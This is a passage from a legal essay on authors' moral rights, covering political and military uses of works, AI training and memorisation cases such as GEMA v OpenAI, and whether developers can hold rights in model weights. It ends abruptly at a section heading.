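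Justice Perram dismissed the claim because the moral rights rules in Australia's Copyright Act don't cover acts done outside the country, and nobody had altered the song in Australia. The songwriters argued that Air France had infringed in Australia by playing the song to callers on hold there. Perram replied that this would count only if the original alteration had been an infringement. Matulionyte (2020), in *‘Love is in the air’ case*, calls this a very strange conclusion, because the court found that Air France had infringed economic rights by playing the result to Australian callers, even though the copying had also happened abroad.

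Perram then explained how he would have ruled if he was wrong about this, treating honour and reputation separately. He thought the advertisement did not harm the songwriters' reputation, since it was rather classy and most listeners would have taken it for an ordinary commercial use. He defined honour as "a personally held set of high-minded principles". The author's own feelings matter, but a court must find the sense of honour objectively reasonable. Vanda and Young were proud of the song and had never agreed to a change in its words, so Perram would have found, with some hesitation, that the change prejudiced their honour.

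The respondents had tried to show that Vanda was not easily offended. He had not been shocked by a licensed deodorant advertisement in which the song played over two copulating frogs. Perram didn't think this helped them, and wrote that it would be surprising if a former pop star who had written a song about love were prudish.

The most useful passage for the novelist is an example Perram gave in passing. He thought that using a work without permission to promote political values the author found repellent might well prejudice the author's honour. The recruiting poster fits that description fairly well. But the remark was only part of a hypothetical finding, so another Australian judge would be free to ignore it.

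English judges have been less receptive. In *Confetti Records v Warner Music UK* (2003), the composer of a garage track objected when a record company released a version with a rap that he said referred to violence and drugs. Justice Lewison found that he could not tell what the words meant without expert help, and compared them to a foreign language. The judge also had no evidence about the composer's honour or reputation, or about any harm to them, and he declined to infer harm. The claim might have succeeded with better evidence, since adding the rap changed the track and so met the British requirement of a "treatment". On the statute's wording, the composer would have had no claim if the company had put the original track on an album he found disgusting.

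An author can also lose if the complaint is about criticism of the author rather than treatment of the work. *Is criticism of the author a breach of his moral rights*, an Australian legal commentary, describes a claim by a Mr Hoser, who writes papers naming new animal species. Other authors had called his species names unscientific and accused him of plagiarism. The judge held that attacking an author's skill and rigour is not derogatory treatment of the work.

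### Governments as defendants

The defendants in these cases include a film studio, a political party, a shopping mall and an airline, but no army. The closest Australian example to a claim against an army is *Ogawa v Spender* (2006), which *Prejudice to Honour or Reputation* mentions in a note. A woman objected that a judge had quoted her email in a judgment, and asked for the quotation to be removed. The court dismissed her claim because judges are immune from being sued for what they do as judges, so it never considered whether the quotation infringed her right. An army might raise a similar immunity, and a court might then dismiss the claim without considering the novelist's honour.

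Courts do sometimes rule against governments, though. In *Amar Nath Sehgal v Union of India* (2005), a sculptor sued the Indian government for taking down and damaging a large bronze mural it had commissioned for a conference hall in Delhi. The Delhi High Court ordered the government to return the remains and pay him 500,000 rupees. Because the case concerned physical damage, it shows that a government can owe an author respect for a work, but not that this duty covers a use that leaves the work unchanged.

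Copyright owners have sometimes won cases against political users by relying on economic rights. In 2014, New Zealand's governing National Party ran a campaign advertisement with music that closely imitated Eminem's "Lose Yourself". His publisher sued for copyright infringement and won without needing to prove offence. A novelist who had sold the copyright couldn't bring the same claim.

### How few claims reach a judgment

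Authors in Australia rarely seem to litigate over moral rights. *Moral rights in Australia* (Bond, 2024) focuses on 14 cases between 2006 and 2024 in which somebody claimed a breach of one or more moral rights. That is less than one a year, even counting claims about attribution as well as integrity. Some claims could not proceed, for instance because the act had taken place abroad. In others, the judge found a breach but declined to award damages.

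Damages can be modest when authors win. In *Perez v Fernandez* (2012), the rapper Pitbull sued an Australian DJ who had added a recording of Pitbull's voice to the start of one of the rapper's songs, making him seem to promote the DJ. The court found that this prejudiced Pitbull's honour or reputation, partly because associations between performers matter a great deal in hip-hop, and awarded him A$10,000. *The moral of the story*, by the Australian legal service for artists Arts Law, reports that in 2026 the Federal Court found that a film company had infringed the moral rights of the documentary director Stephen McCallum.

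Disputes are much more common than judgments. Arts Law's *Integrity issues*, written before any Australian court had decided an integrity claim, describes a study of the organisation's client files from 2006. Hundreds of artists had asked Arts Law for advice about attribution or derogatory use, and mediation was resolving the cases. Only those involved in the mediations know what the artists obtained.

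Generalising from decided cases is risky. George Priest and Benjamin Klein explain why in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984). If both sides can predict who would win, they have good reason to settle and save the legal fees, so the cases that reach a judge are mostly the uncertain ones. Even if authors won half of all judgments, it wouldn't follow that half of all offended authors have a good claim, because those with clearly strong claims may have settled and those with clearly weak ones may have given up after seeing a lawyer.

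Authors must also first find out about the use, still hold the necessary rights, and be able to pay for a lawsuit. Suing can cost a lot relative to what is at stake. In the "Love Is in the Air" case, the parties filed 416 pages of written submissions, while the publisher could claim for only 13 unlicensed downloads, 12 of which had earned $11.50 in total. Most novelists would not start such a case. Low stakes also keep disputes out of the higher courts. The BGH, for example, found Die Höhner's case too small to hear.

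Commentators also select which cases to discuss. Lawyers remember *The Iron Curtain* and Snow's geese because they were early and strange, and a routine defeat in a local court is unlikely to appear in a textbook.

### What successful claims have in common

| Case | Did someone alter the work? | Who saw or heard it? | What might they have connected? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Iron Curtain*, New York | No | Cinema audiences | The composers with an anti-Soviet film | Lost |
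| *The Iron Curtain*, Paris | No | Cinema audiences | The same | Won, possibly on copyright |
| Helene Fischer | No | People at rallies | The singer with the party | Won |
| Die Höhner | No | People at rallies | The mood of the songs with the party | Won |
| Snow's geese | Yes | Shoppers | The sculptor with the ribbons | Won |
| Confetti Records | Yes | Record buyers | The composer with violence and drugs | Lost for lack of evidence |
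| "Love Is in the Air" | Yes | Callers and online viewers | The songwriters with an airline | Lost because the change happened abroad |
| Pitbull | Yes | The DJ's listeners | The rapper with the DJ | Won |

Each successful claim involved an identifiable work and a public audience that might associate the work or its author with something the author rejected. At least in Germany, authors could win even if the work had not been altered. The unsuccessful claims in the table had the same features, but they failed because the judge found no workable standard, the author had no evidence of harm, or the change took place in another country.

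It is harder to tell whether the features are *necessary*. An author can't sue over a use that nobody has noticed, so nearly all decided cases would involve public uses even if the law also protected authors against secret ones. The judges' reasons are therefore better evidence than the pattern of results. The German courts relied on what a song contributes to an event in front of voters, and in its photograph ruling the BGH considered what viewers could see. Neither reason applies well where there is no audience. Perram's idea of honour might apply, since an author can hold high-minded principles in private, but he too was considering an advertisement that people had heard.

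The recruiting poster has all three features, but the novelist would have difficulty proving harm and showing that it outweighed the army's interests. The codebook uses an identifiable work, but it has no audience and so creates no association. It could gain both if someone leaked the army's secret and newspapers reported it. The novelist might then be able to show real distress and even some damage to reputation, but a judge would have to decide whether the army's use of the book or the publicity had caused the harm.

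## Whether the integrity right reaches AI training and deployment

A court in Munich has twice had the chance to decide whether the output of an AI system infringes the integrity right, and both times it left the question open. Without a ruling to rely on, an author has to take the ordinary requirements of the right and ask whether an AI system meets them:

1. Does the model contain the work, or did the work only help to shape it?
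2. Has anyone altered the work, or used it in a way that the law counts?
3. Does an audience connect the work with the use?
4. Has the use harmed the author's honour or reputation?
5. Does an exception or defence excuse it?
6. Whom can the author sue, and under which country's law?

### Where the photograph is

The legal scholar Rita Matulionyte devised a useful test case on the Kluwer Copyright Blog. A photographer who strongly opposes public surveillance posts a picture of a friend on Facebook, Clearview uses it to develop its face-recognition technology, and the police arrest the friend with Clearview's help.

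The example leaves open how Clearview used the photograph, and a good deal depends on that. A face-recognition system usually has two parts. A neural network turns each face into a list of numbers, so that two pictures of the same person produce similar lists. A gallery holds pictures of people along with their lists, and the system searches it for the closest match to an unknown face. Clearview could have used the photograph to train the network, put it in the gallery, or both. If the photograph was in the gallery, it may be the picture that led the police to the friend. If it was only used for training, it was one of a great many pictures that each shifted the network's weights slightly, and the police probably identified the friend from a different picture.

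### Whether a model contains the works it learned from

The gallery plainly contains the photograph, but courts disagree about whether a trained network contains the works it learned from. The answer affects objections to how a model is used. If the weights contain a story, an army that runs the model is using the story, much as it used the novel in the codebook case. If they don't, the developer was the last to use the story, perhaps years before the army became a customer.

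*GEMA v OpenAI* concerned the lyrics of nine German songs. GEMA's lawyers typed simple questions into ChatGPT, such as what the words of a named song were. Without a web search, ChatGPT returned much of the text, some of it altered. Munich's regional court (LG München I) ruled for GEMA in November 2025. Its judgment is published as *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025) ("unlawful reproduction through memorisation of works in and by an AI language model").

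OpenAI argued that its weights reflect only patterns learned from the whole training set. The judges replied that it doesn't matter how a model stores a lyric if a simple question brings it back. They compared the weights to an MP3 file, which discards part of the sound, and to a JPEG file, which scatters the information about a picture. OpenAI also got its model to produce lines from two of the songs with a prompt of thirteen small tasks, one of which asked for the German word for an appliance that moves air with rotor blades. This was presumably meant to show that a user's instructions could account for the lyrics, but the judges thought the prompt had little in common with asking for the words of a song.

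In July 2026 the same court applied this reasoning to a music generator in *GEMA v Suno*. GEMA's staff and lawyers entered the original lyrics of six songs, each with its title and a genre, and Suno composed melodies that the judges recognised as the originals. They entered the same prompt between 4 and 176 times per song, and GEMA picked the most striking result. LG München I (2026) held that repeating a prompt doesn't steer the model towards an answer. Suno had over two million visitors in one month, so the judges thought one recognisable copy in 176 attempts would be enough to infringe.

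A week before the OpenAI ruling, a London judge reached the opposite result in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. The judge accepted expert evidence that an image model learns statistical patterns and doesn't store its training pictures. The model's weights took up 3.44 gigabytes, roughly 64,000 times less than the training collection's 220 or so terabytes. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm's comparison of the cases, attributes the different results mainly to the evidence presented. The London judge accepted that models can memorise, but Getty had not shown that this model had memorised any of its pictures. That explanation seems right, and it suggests that a British judge shown GEMA's evidence might well have agreed with the court in Munich.

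Neither approach helps the photographer with the face-recognition network, because it doesn't produce pictures and no simple prompt would recover the photograph from it. A novelist whose short story was on only one website would probably struggle too, because models mostly memorise texts that appear many times in their training data.

The Munich reasoning, though, comes close to giving the songwriters a veto over use. If a model's weights contain a lyric, anyone who copies the weights onto a German server also copies the lyric, whatever they plan to use the model for. An author whose work a model has memorised could in principle object when an army installs the model, without claiming harm to their honour. But this power comes from an economic right, so it belongs to whoever holds the copyright, and that person may be willing to sell the army a licence.

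### The photographer's claim under five laws

**Australia.** Matulionyte (2023), in *Can AI infringe moral rights of authors*, takes Australia as a case study and asks whether its law needs reform. She thinks a photographer whose picture Clearview used could easily show that nobody gave credit for it. Harm to reputation would be difficult to prove, because the public doesn't know whose photographs Clearview used. A claim of harm to honour is more promising, since the Federal Court, in the "Love Is in the Air" case, defined honour partly by the author's own principles. But she thinks a court would very likely find the use reasonable given its purpose, and the claim would fail.

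Her prediction is less likely to hold if the defendant is Clearview. The Queensland Law Handbook explains that the court has to consider the purpose, manner and context of the use. In 2021 Australia's privacy commissioner found that Clearview had broken privacy law by collecting people's face images without consent, and a judge might hesitate to call that reasonable. A police force that followed its own rules would have a better defence.

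Another problem is that Clearview, an American company, probably did its copying and training in the United States, and the Federal Court held that Australia's moral rights rules don't cover acts done abroad. The photographer would have a stronger complaint about a search that police ran in Australia, but only if the picture was in the gallery.

The photographer's chances are probably best in Canada. Canadian law covers using a work "in association with a product, service, cause or institution", and it has no general defence of reasonableness for infringing the integrity right. Matulionyte describes Australia's broad defence as quite unusual, and says the government added it to keep out frivolous claims. The Canadian wording also lets the photographer rely on the association with Clearview's product, without having to show that the police themselves used the photograph. If Clearview used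 the photograph only for training, the photographer would find it harder to argue that the use was "in association with" anything, because no customer sees the photograph.

The photographer would still have to prove harm to honour or reputation, and Canadian judges have wanted more evidence than the author's own feelings. The photographer could cite Canada's privacy commissioners, who concluded in 2021 that Clearview's scraping was illegal mass surveillance. Their finding is evidence that reasonable people object to the product, but it doesn't show that those people think less of the photographers whose pictures Clearview scraped.

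**Germany.** Under the Höhner ruling, using a work in a harmful way can infringe the integrity right even if nobody changes the work. But that ruling depended on what voters heard in a market square, whereas only a few officers see the result of a police search. A judge would then weigh the photographer's interests against the public's interest in policing. I expect the police would win, because the photographer had put the picture online and the friend suffered most.

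German law might not apply to the training. In the Suno case, the Munich judges applied American law to training in the United States, because courts decide copyright disputes under the law of the country for which the author claims protection. A photographer who sued in Munich over training in America would therefore have to rely on American moral rights.

In Britain, authors can generally complain about an alteration only when the altered version reaches the public. Clearview may well have cropped and resized the picture, and Suno altered its recordings much more, cutting them into slices of roughly 10 to 50 milliseconds and deliberately discarding detail. But training copies stay on the developer's machines. If the police see the photograph unaltered in the gallery, there has been no "treatment" of it. The photographer also can't complain about the missing credit without having formally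 asserted the right to be named.

In the United States, the Visual Artists Rights Act doesn't cover a Facebook snapshot. The photographer could sue for ordinary copyright infringement, and a court would decide whether the copying was fair use. *Who Owns the Output?* (Mezzi, Mertzani and colleagues, 2025) describes another claim that American plaintiffs have brought against AI developers, for removing information that identifies the author. The plaintiff must show that the defendant knew, or had reason to know, that the removal would help to cause or hide an infringement. Neither claim depends on whether the photographer objects to surveillance.

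In several of these countries the friend has a better claim than the photographer, because privacy law protects the person in the picture. Regulators in Australia and Canada have already applied privacy law to Clearview.

The pacifist novelist has a weaker case than the photographer throughout. Clearview's product exists to identify people, so anyone who objects to surveillance can object to the product itself. A general-purpose language model serves hospitals and schools as well as armies, and the novelist objects to only some of its customers. The story also isn't kept in anything like Clearview's gallery, unless the army's system retrieves it from a stored collection of documents while answering a question.

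### What mining exceptions leave alone

The European Union directive's mining exception lifts only certain economic rights, so it does not settle moral claims over training. Matulionyte thinks it is obvious that the exception does not cover moral rights. She asks whether member states should extend it to those rights or let authors sue when training harms their honour.

The Munich judges also read the exception narrowly as a limit on economic rights. They thought it covers copies that a developer makes while assembling a training collection, because analysing a text for information takes nothing from the author's market. In their view, it does not cover a copy that ends up inside the model. They added that if developers cannot prevent memorisation with current techniques, the exception does not allow them to train on protected works at all. If higher courts agree, many developers in Germany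 will need licences.

Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, reports that the judges also refused to infer that rightsholders had consented, because training a language model isn't a common use that rightsholders should expect. This reasoning supports the earlier argument from consent, at least for works published before generative AI became widely known.

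Japan's exception is broader. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act lets people exploit a work in any way necessary for purposes such as data analysis, as long as they do not aim to let anyone enjoy the thoughts or feelings the work expresses and do not unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests. Unlike the European exception for commercial mining, Article 30-4 has no opt-out. But Article 50 provides that the limits on copyright, including this one, do not affect authors' moral rights.

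This matters because Article 113 of the same Act treats exploiting a work in a way that harms the author's honour or reputation as an infringement of moral rights. In Japanese, Articles 30-4 and 113 use the same verb for "exploit". A Japanese author can therefore argue that training is an exploitation, that Article 30-4 excuses it only as a matter of copyright, and that Article 113 still applies. The argument is sound, but the author must also show that the way the developer exploited the work harmed their honour or reputation. A judge could easily conclude that analysing a story in a data centre did no such harm, whatever a customer later did with the model.

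In *Fair use is compatible with moral rights*, the Australian Law Reform Commission, which advises the government, concludes that a more open copyright exception would not undermine moral rights, partly because these rights already depend on what is reasonable in the circumstances.

Authors who never opted out, or who live in a country that doesn't offer the choice, therefore keep whatever integrity right they had. But the exception doesn't expand that right, so an author who couldn't prove harm to honour before the exception still can't.

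### The developer or the police

In the recruiting poster case, the army both uses the paragraph and chooses the offensive purpose. With AI, two parties usually do these things separately. The developer copies the work, often before anyone has thought of the eventual use, and the deployer later chooses the purpose without handling the work. If an author sues, the developer will argue that it harmed nobody's honour, and the deployer will argue that it never used the work.

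The GEMA rulings help with only part of this. The Munich judges held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the altered lyrics because OpenAI had chosen the training data and designed the model. They left open whether a user who provokes an output with elaborate prompts could be responsible for it. Holding the developer responsible makes sense for outputs that reproduce a song, but the developer has much less influence over a customer's decision to use a model in a war.

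The integrity right concerns treatment of the author's work, so selling a model to an army counts as treating a story only if the model contains that story. Claims against the developer, like those against the deployer, therefore depend partly on what is in the weights. An author might object that the developer knows what the army will use the model for. That is a fair moral point, and it explains why the novelist would be angrier with a company that signs a military contract than with one that publishes its weights for everybody, but it doesn't change what the right covers.

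### Why courts have not needed the integrity right

The Munich judges could have considered moral rights in GEMA's ChatGPT case, because the chatbot had returned garbled versions of GEMA members' lyrics. They declined to decide whether this distorted the works under section 14, the integrity provision of German copyright law, because GEMA had already won an injunction based on its members' economic rights. They declined for the same reason in the Suno case, where the generator had produced altered versions of the songs.

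This is likely to happen again, because an author who can stop the copying has no need to argue about honour. The integrity right matters when the author can't stop the copying, because an exception allows it or because the author has sold or licensed the economic rights. These authors are also the least likely to have a collecting society willing to pay for the case.

The judges did rule on one claim about the lyricists personally, and GEMA lost it. ChatGPT had named some of the lyricists as the authors of the altered texts, and GEMA argued that this infringed their general right of personality, which in German law protects a person's dignity and self-development. The judges gave several reasons for refusing:

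- For two of the songs, ChatGPT had credited the bands who performed them and not the lyricists.
- The right protects people from being credited with *somebody else's* work, but these were altered versions of the lyricists' own.
- A wrong credit affected only their professional lives, where the law steps in only if the effects are severe, such as stigma or social exclusion.

The last two reasons are more encouraging for the novelist than for the lyricists. If a chatbot invented a story glorifying war and credited it to a well-known pacifist, the story would not be an altered version of the pacifist's work, and the false credit might do serious damage. But the pacifist's claim would be about the false credit, and it would not require that the pacifist's work was in the training data.

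GEMA also relied on the lyricists' right to decide whether their names appear on their works. The judges saw no need for this, since OpenAI could no longer use the altered lyrics. They accepted that an author who has to accept an altered version, or chooses to, can still insist that it doesn't carry their name. This small remedy would be available to authors who can't stop the copying.

In the United States, the largest recovery so far also came from economic rights. The $1.5 billion settlement in *Bartz v Anthropic*, approved in July 2026, followed a ruling against the pirated copies, not against training itself, as Southern Cross University points out. It pays about $3,100, before legal costs, for each of the roughly 482,000 works on the settlement's list, and gives the authors no say over who uses Claude or for what.

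None of the European rulings settles the question. Meese notes that the OpenAI judgment is not final, and its published version lists an appeal at Munich's higher regional court but no decision date. The Suno ruling is also a first-instance judgment.

The EU Court of Justice held its first hearing on generative AI and copyright on 10 March 2026, according to the European Commission's advice service IP Helpdesk (2026). In the Hungarian case *Like Company v Google*, Like Company accuses Google's Gemini chatbot of reproducing news content without permission. The European Copyright Society, a group of copyright scholars, sees the case as a chance to define what AI training EU law permits and when an output infringes. Mondaq's *First ever CJEU case on generative AI and copyright* (2025) said a ruling was not expected until 2027. Even a sweeping judgment would not change the integrity right, because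 EU law doesn't harmonise moral rights. But if the court decides that a model's weights can contain a work, authors will find it easier to argue that a deployer is using their work.

### What lawmakers have proposed

On 10 March 2026, the day of that hearing, the European Parliament adopted a resolution on copyright and generative AI. It calls for fair payment for past uses of works and rejects a global training licence in return for a flat-rate payment. It also suggests that the EU's intellectual property office act as a trusted intermediary, to give authors a simple and cheap way to exclude their works. The resolution is not binding. If lawmakers carried it out, authors could keep their works out of future models and perhaps be paid for past uses, but they could not allow a medical use while refusing a military one.

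The British government has withdrawn its preference for a text and data mining exception with an opt-out and hasn't chosen a replacement. Its report on copyright and AI mentions that authors have moral rights under British law. None of the 40 documents in Kochetkov's survey, including this report, applies those rights to training data. They leave open whether deleting authors' names from a dataset infringes the attribution right, and whether training can infringe the integrity right.

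One person coded the survey's documents, but this matters little because it is fairly easy to tell whether a document applies moral rights to training. A more important limit is that Kochetkov chose documents about the use of works as training data and left out questions about outputs, where moral rights are easiest to apply. The collection also ends in June 2026, a month before the Suno judgment. The finding is therefore good evidence that lawmakers who write about training have ignored moral rights, but weaker evidence about AI law as a whole.

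A French bill addresses a different obstacle, that authors often can't prove a developer used their work. It would presume that an AI system had used a protected work once some sign made this plausible, such as an output that resembles the work, and the developer would have to prove otherwise. The bill is mainly meant to help authors get paid. But French authors can rely on their right to respect for a work without proving harm to their honour, so the presumption could remove the other main difficulty of proof. They would still have to persuade a judge that a use of the AI system, such as helping an army choose targets, disrespects a work that nobody has altered and that the army has never read.

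## Whether a developer can claim moral rights in its own model

An army that runs a language model is certainly using the developer's product, but it may never have used the novelist's short story. The developer therefore avoids the argument that gives contributors the most trouble, which is whether their work was used at all. The developer's difficulty is showing that the model is a "work" and that the developer is its "author" under the statutes.

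Suppose a developer lets an army install a copy of its model to summarise reports. The army then fine-tunes the copy to choose targets and fire on them without human approval. The army has altered the model for a purpose the developer strongly opposes, and newspapers will probably name the developer when something goes wrong. A songwriter whose work was altered and used in a comparable way would have a fair chance of winning a moral rights claim in Germany or Canada.

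### Did anybody write the weights?

A model usually comes as two files, as Sousa e Silva (2024), in *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?*, explains. A short run file sets out the model's structure, and a much larger file holds the weights. Programmers wrote the run file, and copyright covers it like any other software. But the army could run the same weights with a different run file, so the developer needs rights in the weights themselves. Sousa e Silva sees three obstacles to copyright in them:

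1. Weights are numbers, and nobody wrote them in a programming language.
2. No programmer controls what the numbers turn out to be.
3. Each weight is a simple instruction that can only take the form of a number, and the EU Court of Justice has held that expression dictated by technical function isn't original.

He has answers to the first two. Compiled software is also a string of numbers that people can't read, and whoever directs the training might have enough control to count as the model's author. He finds the third harder to overcome.

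The second obstacle is probably more serious in the United States than he suggests, because American copyright requires a human author. UCLA's *AI, Copyright Law, and Work-Made-For-Hire* draws that conclusion from Thaler's failed attempt to copyright a work that an AI system had made autonomously. Ham's *Can AI-Generated Works Be Copyrighted?* adds that the Supreme Court declined to revisit the rule in 2026 and that even a very detailed prompt doesn't make the user an author. These rules concern what models produce, and engineers do more than write prompts, since they choose the data and settings and decide when to stop training. But they don't choose any of the numbers in the model, so their position is similar to that of someone who describes a picture and accepts what the machine draws.

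A developer that overcomes these obstacles must also explain whose expression the weights contain. To claim moral rights, it would have to argue that the weights contain its own expression, while presumably still denying, as OpenAI did in Munich, that they contain anyone else's work. It might argue that the model's character is its own expression, even though the vocabulary belongs to everyone. Even if a court accepted that, French and Chinese copyright laws protect adaptations only without prejudice to rights in the original works, so the developer's success would not extinguish the novelist's claim.

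Sousa e Silva prefers the EU's database right, which gives the maker of a database 15 years of control over the extraction and reuse of a substantial part of it, if the maker invested substantially in the contents. He thinks a file of weights can qualify as a database but concedes that the investment requirement is hard to satisfy. The EU Court of Justice counts money spent on collecting existing materials but not on creating new ones. He argues that training collects and organises numbers that in some sense already exist in the data, but that is a strained description of a process that produces numbers nobody had before. Only makers based in the EU can hold the right, so it would not help an American company. It is also an economic right, so it might let a French developer stop an army from copying its weights whether or not the copying harmed the developer's honour.

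### Laws that leave software out

If a court accepted that weights are a work, it would probably class them as software, and several laws give software authors weaker moral rights than they give novelists. Section 81 of Britain's *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* provides that the integrity right "does not apply to a computer program or to any computer-generated work". This excludes weights that count as a program, and it probably also excludes weights that don't count as one because a machine produced them, since those would be computer-generated.

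French law is less severe. Under Article L121-7 of the Intellectual Property Code, in the translation on WIPO's site, the author of software can't withdraw it. Nor can the author oppose changes by someone who has acquired the right to modify it, unless the changes harm the author's honour or reputation. Novelists don't have to prove such harm. The limit on objections covers only modification, so it's unclear from the text whether a software author could object to an offensive use of an unmodified program.

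On the facts above, the developer would not need that argument, because the army modified the model. If the developer had never granted the army a right to make changes, the restriction on software authors wouldn't apply, and the developer would have the ordinary French right to respect for its work, provided that French law regarded it as an author.

### Companies as authors

Companies usually have no moral rights to assert, but Japan is a clear exception. Article 15 in CRIC's *Copyright Law of Japan*, an English translation, makes an employer the author of a work if:

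- an employee made it on the employer's initiative and as part of the job;
- the employer publishes it as its own; and
- no contract or work rule provides otherwise.

In Japan, an employer doesn't have to publish a computer program to count as its author. Article 17 gives every author moral rights as well as copyright, so a Japanese software company holds moral rights from the start, without getting them from its staff.

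The developer could rely on two provisions against the army. Article 20 forbids modifications against the author's intention, except those needed to make a program run more effectively. The army might claim this exception for its fine-tuning, but training a model to fire on people changes what the model does. Article 113(11), as numbered in CRIC's newer translation, *Copyright Law of Japan* (2026), forbids exploiting a work in a way that harms its author's honour or reputation. A company's reputation could easily suffer if its model chose the wrong target. But running the model might not count as exploiting it. Article 113(5) makes it an infringement to knowingly use a pirated program in business, a rule that would be unnecessary if running a program were normally an infringement. The developer would have a stronger argument if it objected to the copy the army made when it installed the model.

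All of this assumes that weights count as a work under Japan's Copyright Act. The Act defines a work as a creative expression of thoughts or sentiments, and a program as a set of instructions written for a computer. Neither definition fits weights very well.

China also lets companies be authors. Under Article 11 of the *Copyright Law of the People's Republic of China (2020 Amendment)*, available in English on WILMap, a company counts as the author of a work if it presided over the work's creation, the work expresses its will, and it bears responsibility for the result. The integrity right protects against distortion and modification, has no time limit, and isn't expressly limited to harm to the author's honour. But Article 24 lets state organs use published works without permission or payment, within a reasonable scope, to carry out their duties. They must name the author and not unreasonably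 harm the author's lawful interests. A Chinese developer that has published its weights would therefore struggle to object when the Chinese army uses them, though it could still argue that retraining them for a weapon goes beyond reasonable use.

French law has a narrower exception for collective works. When a company publishes such a work under its own name, and its makers' contributions have merged into the whole, "the author's rights" vest in the company. Under another provision of the code, those rights include moral ones. A model built by several hundred engineers fits this description rather well, so a French company may have a better claim than it would under the general principle.

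### The engineers' own rights

If the company has no moral rights, the people who built the model might. French law is the most generous to them on paper. An employment contract doesn't take away an author's rights, and a special rule on software gives the employer only the economic rights. An engineer could therefore object if someone modified the software in a way that harmed her honour. But if the model is a collective work, the company holds the rights. Even if it isn't, she would have to show that the weights are partly her creation and that the use reflects on her.

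For software made mainly with an employer's resources and under its responsibility, Chinese law leaves employees only the right to have their names on it. In Japan the employer is the author, so the employees have no moral rights to waive. British employees keep the integrity right in works other than software, subject to section 82 of the 1988 Act, *Qualification of right in certain cases* (2012). They can object to something the copyright owner has authorised only if the work names them as its author and there is no sufficient disclaimer.

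Oddly, the British rule makes an employee's objection strongest when her employer also objects, because the army then has no authorisation to rely on. An engineer who disagrees with her own company's military contract, the more common situation, has almost no protection. Article L121-7-1 of the French code, reproduced in French Business Law's *Article L121-7-1*, puts government-employed engineers in much the same position. They can't oppose changes their superiors make in the interest of the service unless the changes harm their honour or reputation.

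### Suing the American government

American law doesn't give software authors an integrity right, so a developer would have to rely on copyright. If the weights are protected and the army exceeds its licence, that may be infringement. But as with the recruiting poster, 28 U.S.C. § 1498(b) rules out an injunction. The statute, reproduced in GovInfo's *Patent and copyright cases*, makes a suit for damages in the Court of Federal Claims the "exclusive action" for infringement by the United States. The developer could recover reasonable compensation, including the minimum statutory damages, but the army could keep using the model.

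The same rule covers contractors who infringe with the government's authorisation or consent. *Immunities and Defenses for Government Contractors, Part 2* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Wiley, points out that a contractor can have an ordinary copyright suit dismissed. So if a defence company built the targeting system around the model, the developer couldn't get an injunction against that company either. Section 1498 doesn't apply to claims that arise in a foreign country, which could matter if the army fine-tuned the model at a base overseas.

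Technical locks may not help much. Loeb & Loeb's *Blueport Company LLC v. United States* (2008) describes a programmer named Davenport who built an expiry date into a program the Air Force used. The government hired another firm, which altered the code so that the program kept working. Blueport, which owned the rights, sued for infringement and for breaking the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids getting around technical protections. The Court of Federal Claims dismissed both claims because the government had not waived its immunity, and the appeal failed. The infringement claim failed because of a limit on government employees' works, which wouldn't affect an outside developer. But the ruling on the Act would also apply to a developer that trained its model to refuse certain orders, so it could not sue the government under that Act for removing the refusals.

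Suing for damages is also slow. Geospatial Technology Associates sued several agencies, including the Army and the Air Force, in March 2016. Crowell & Moring's *Contractor’s Copyright Infringement Claims Raise Issues That “Must be Addressed at Trial”* (2024) reports that in May 2024 the court refused to dismiss the case and held that it needed a trial.

A developer will often have no infringement to sue over because it has already licensed others to modify its model. Trope explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that the Defense Department aims to obtain licences that let it modify and upgrade the AI systems it buys, with or without the original contractor.

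### Retraining a model as compelled speech

An American developer may do better to argue that the government can't force it to *make* something. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not require a web designer, Lorie Smith, to create custom wedding websites for same-sex couples against her beliefs, because the First Amendment protects people from having to create expression they reject. In March 2026 Doğa Özden, then a third-year law student at Cornell, applied this to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Özden, in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, reasons as follows:

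1. Anthropic writes a "constitution", a document of about 30,000 words that sets out the values its Claude models should have. Writing it is plainly speech.
2. Training a model on the document takes human judgement. Researchers decide how often the model should revise its answers, whether it refuses too much or too little, and when to stop. So training is expressive too.
3. The weights are the finished work, as the website was in Smith's case.
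4. Anthropic could have satisfied the Pentagon only by rewriting the constitution and training new models on it.
5. The government was therefore trying to compel Anthropic to create an expressive work that it rejects.

The argument does not depend on whether a model's answers are its developer's speech. Treating them as such could make developers liable for defamation. EFF and others had done so in a brief supporting Anthropic, relying on an older case about schoolchildren whom the state forced to salute the flag. Özden thinks their theory leaves a gap. If only the answers are speech, the government could force the company to retrain the model, take the weights and run the model itself, and then nobody would attribute the answers to the company.

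The obvious objection is that Claude is a product. Smith won because her websites were custom work, and Özden himself contrasts them with "cookie-cutter" ones. A model sold to millions of customers looks more like a template, which people don't take to express its maker's view of each wedding. Anthropic has a partial answer, because it built a separate set of models, Claude Gov, for national security customers, and these are more like Smith's custom sites. But Colorado had also agreed before trial that Smith's websites were expressive. No government is likely to concede that about a file of numbers, and the lack of human control that weakens a copyright claim would be a problem here too.

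The fourth step looks weakest. Claude Gov's constitution isn't public, so Özden has to infer that the model would refuse some of what the Pentagon wanted. Trope describes the dispute as one over contract terms. If the Pentagon mainly objected to a clause forbidding certain uses, Anthropic could have deleted the clause without retraining the model. But according to Özden, the Pentagon's chief technology officer publicly complained about the constitution, so a court would have to decide what the government demanded.

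Smith feared prosecution by a regulator, whereas a government acting as a customer doesn't force anyone to speak by buying its software elsewhere. Anthropic has a stronger position than a rejected bidder because the government blacklisted it, but Özden accepts that Anthropic must also prove the blacklisting was retaliation.

Özden worries that, if he is right, a law against training robots to kill would face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a law is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. He imagines a company called Murderbot Inc. using this to protect its bodyguard robots. He answers that lawmakers could forbid robots to kill instead, and the company could comply with a hardware lock or a filter. Having no protection seems worse to him, since Congress could then require every model to praise the president. This is a reasonable trade, although it protects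 developers with bad values as much as those with good ones.

### Developers compared with contributors

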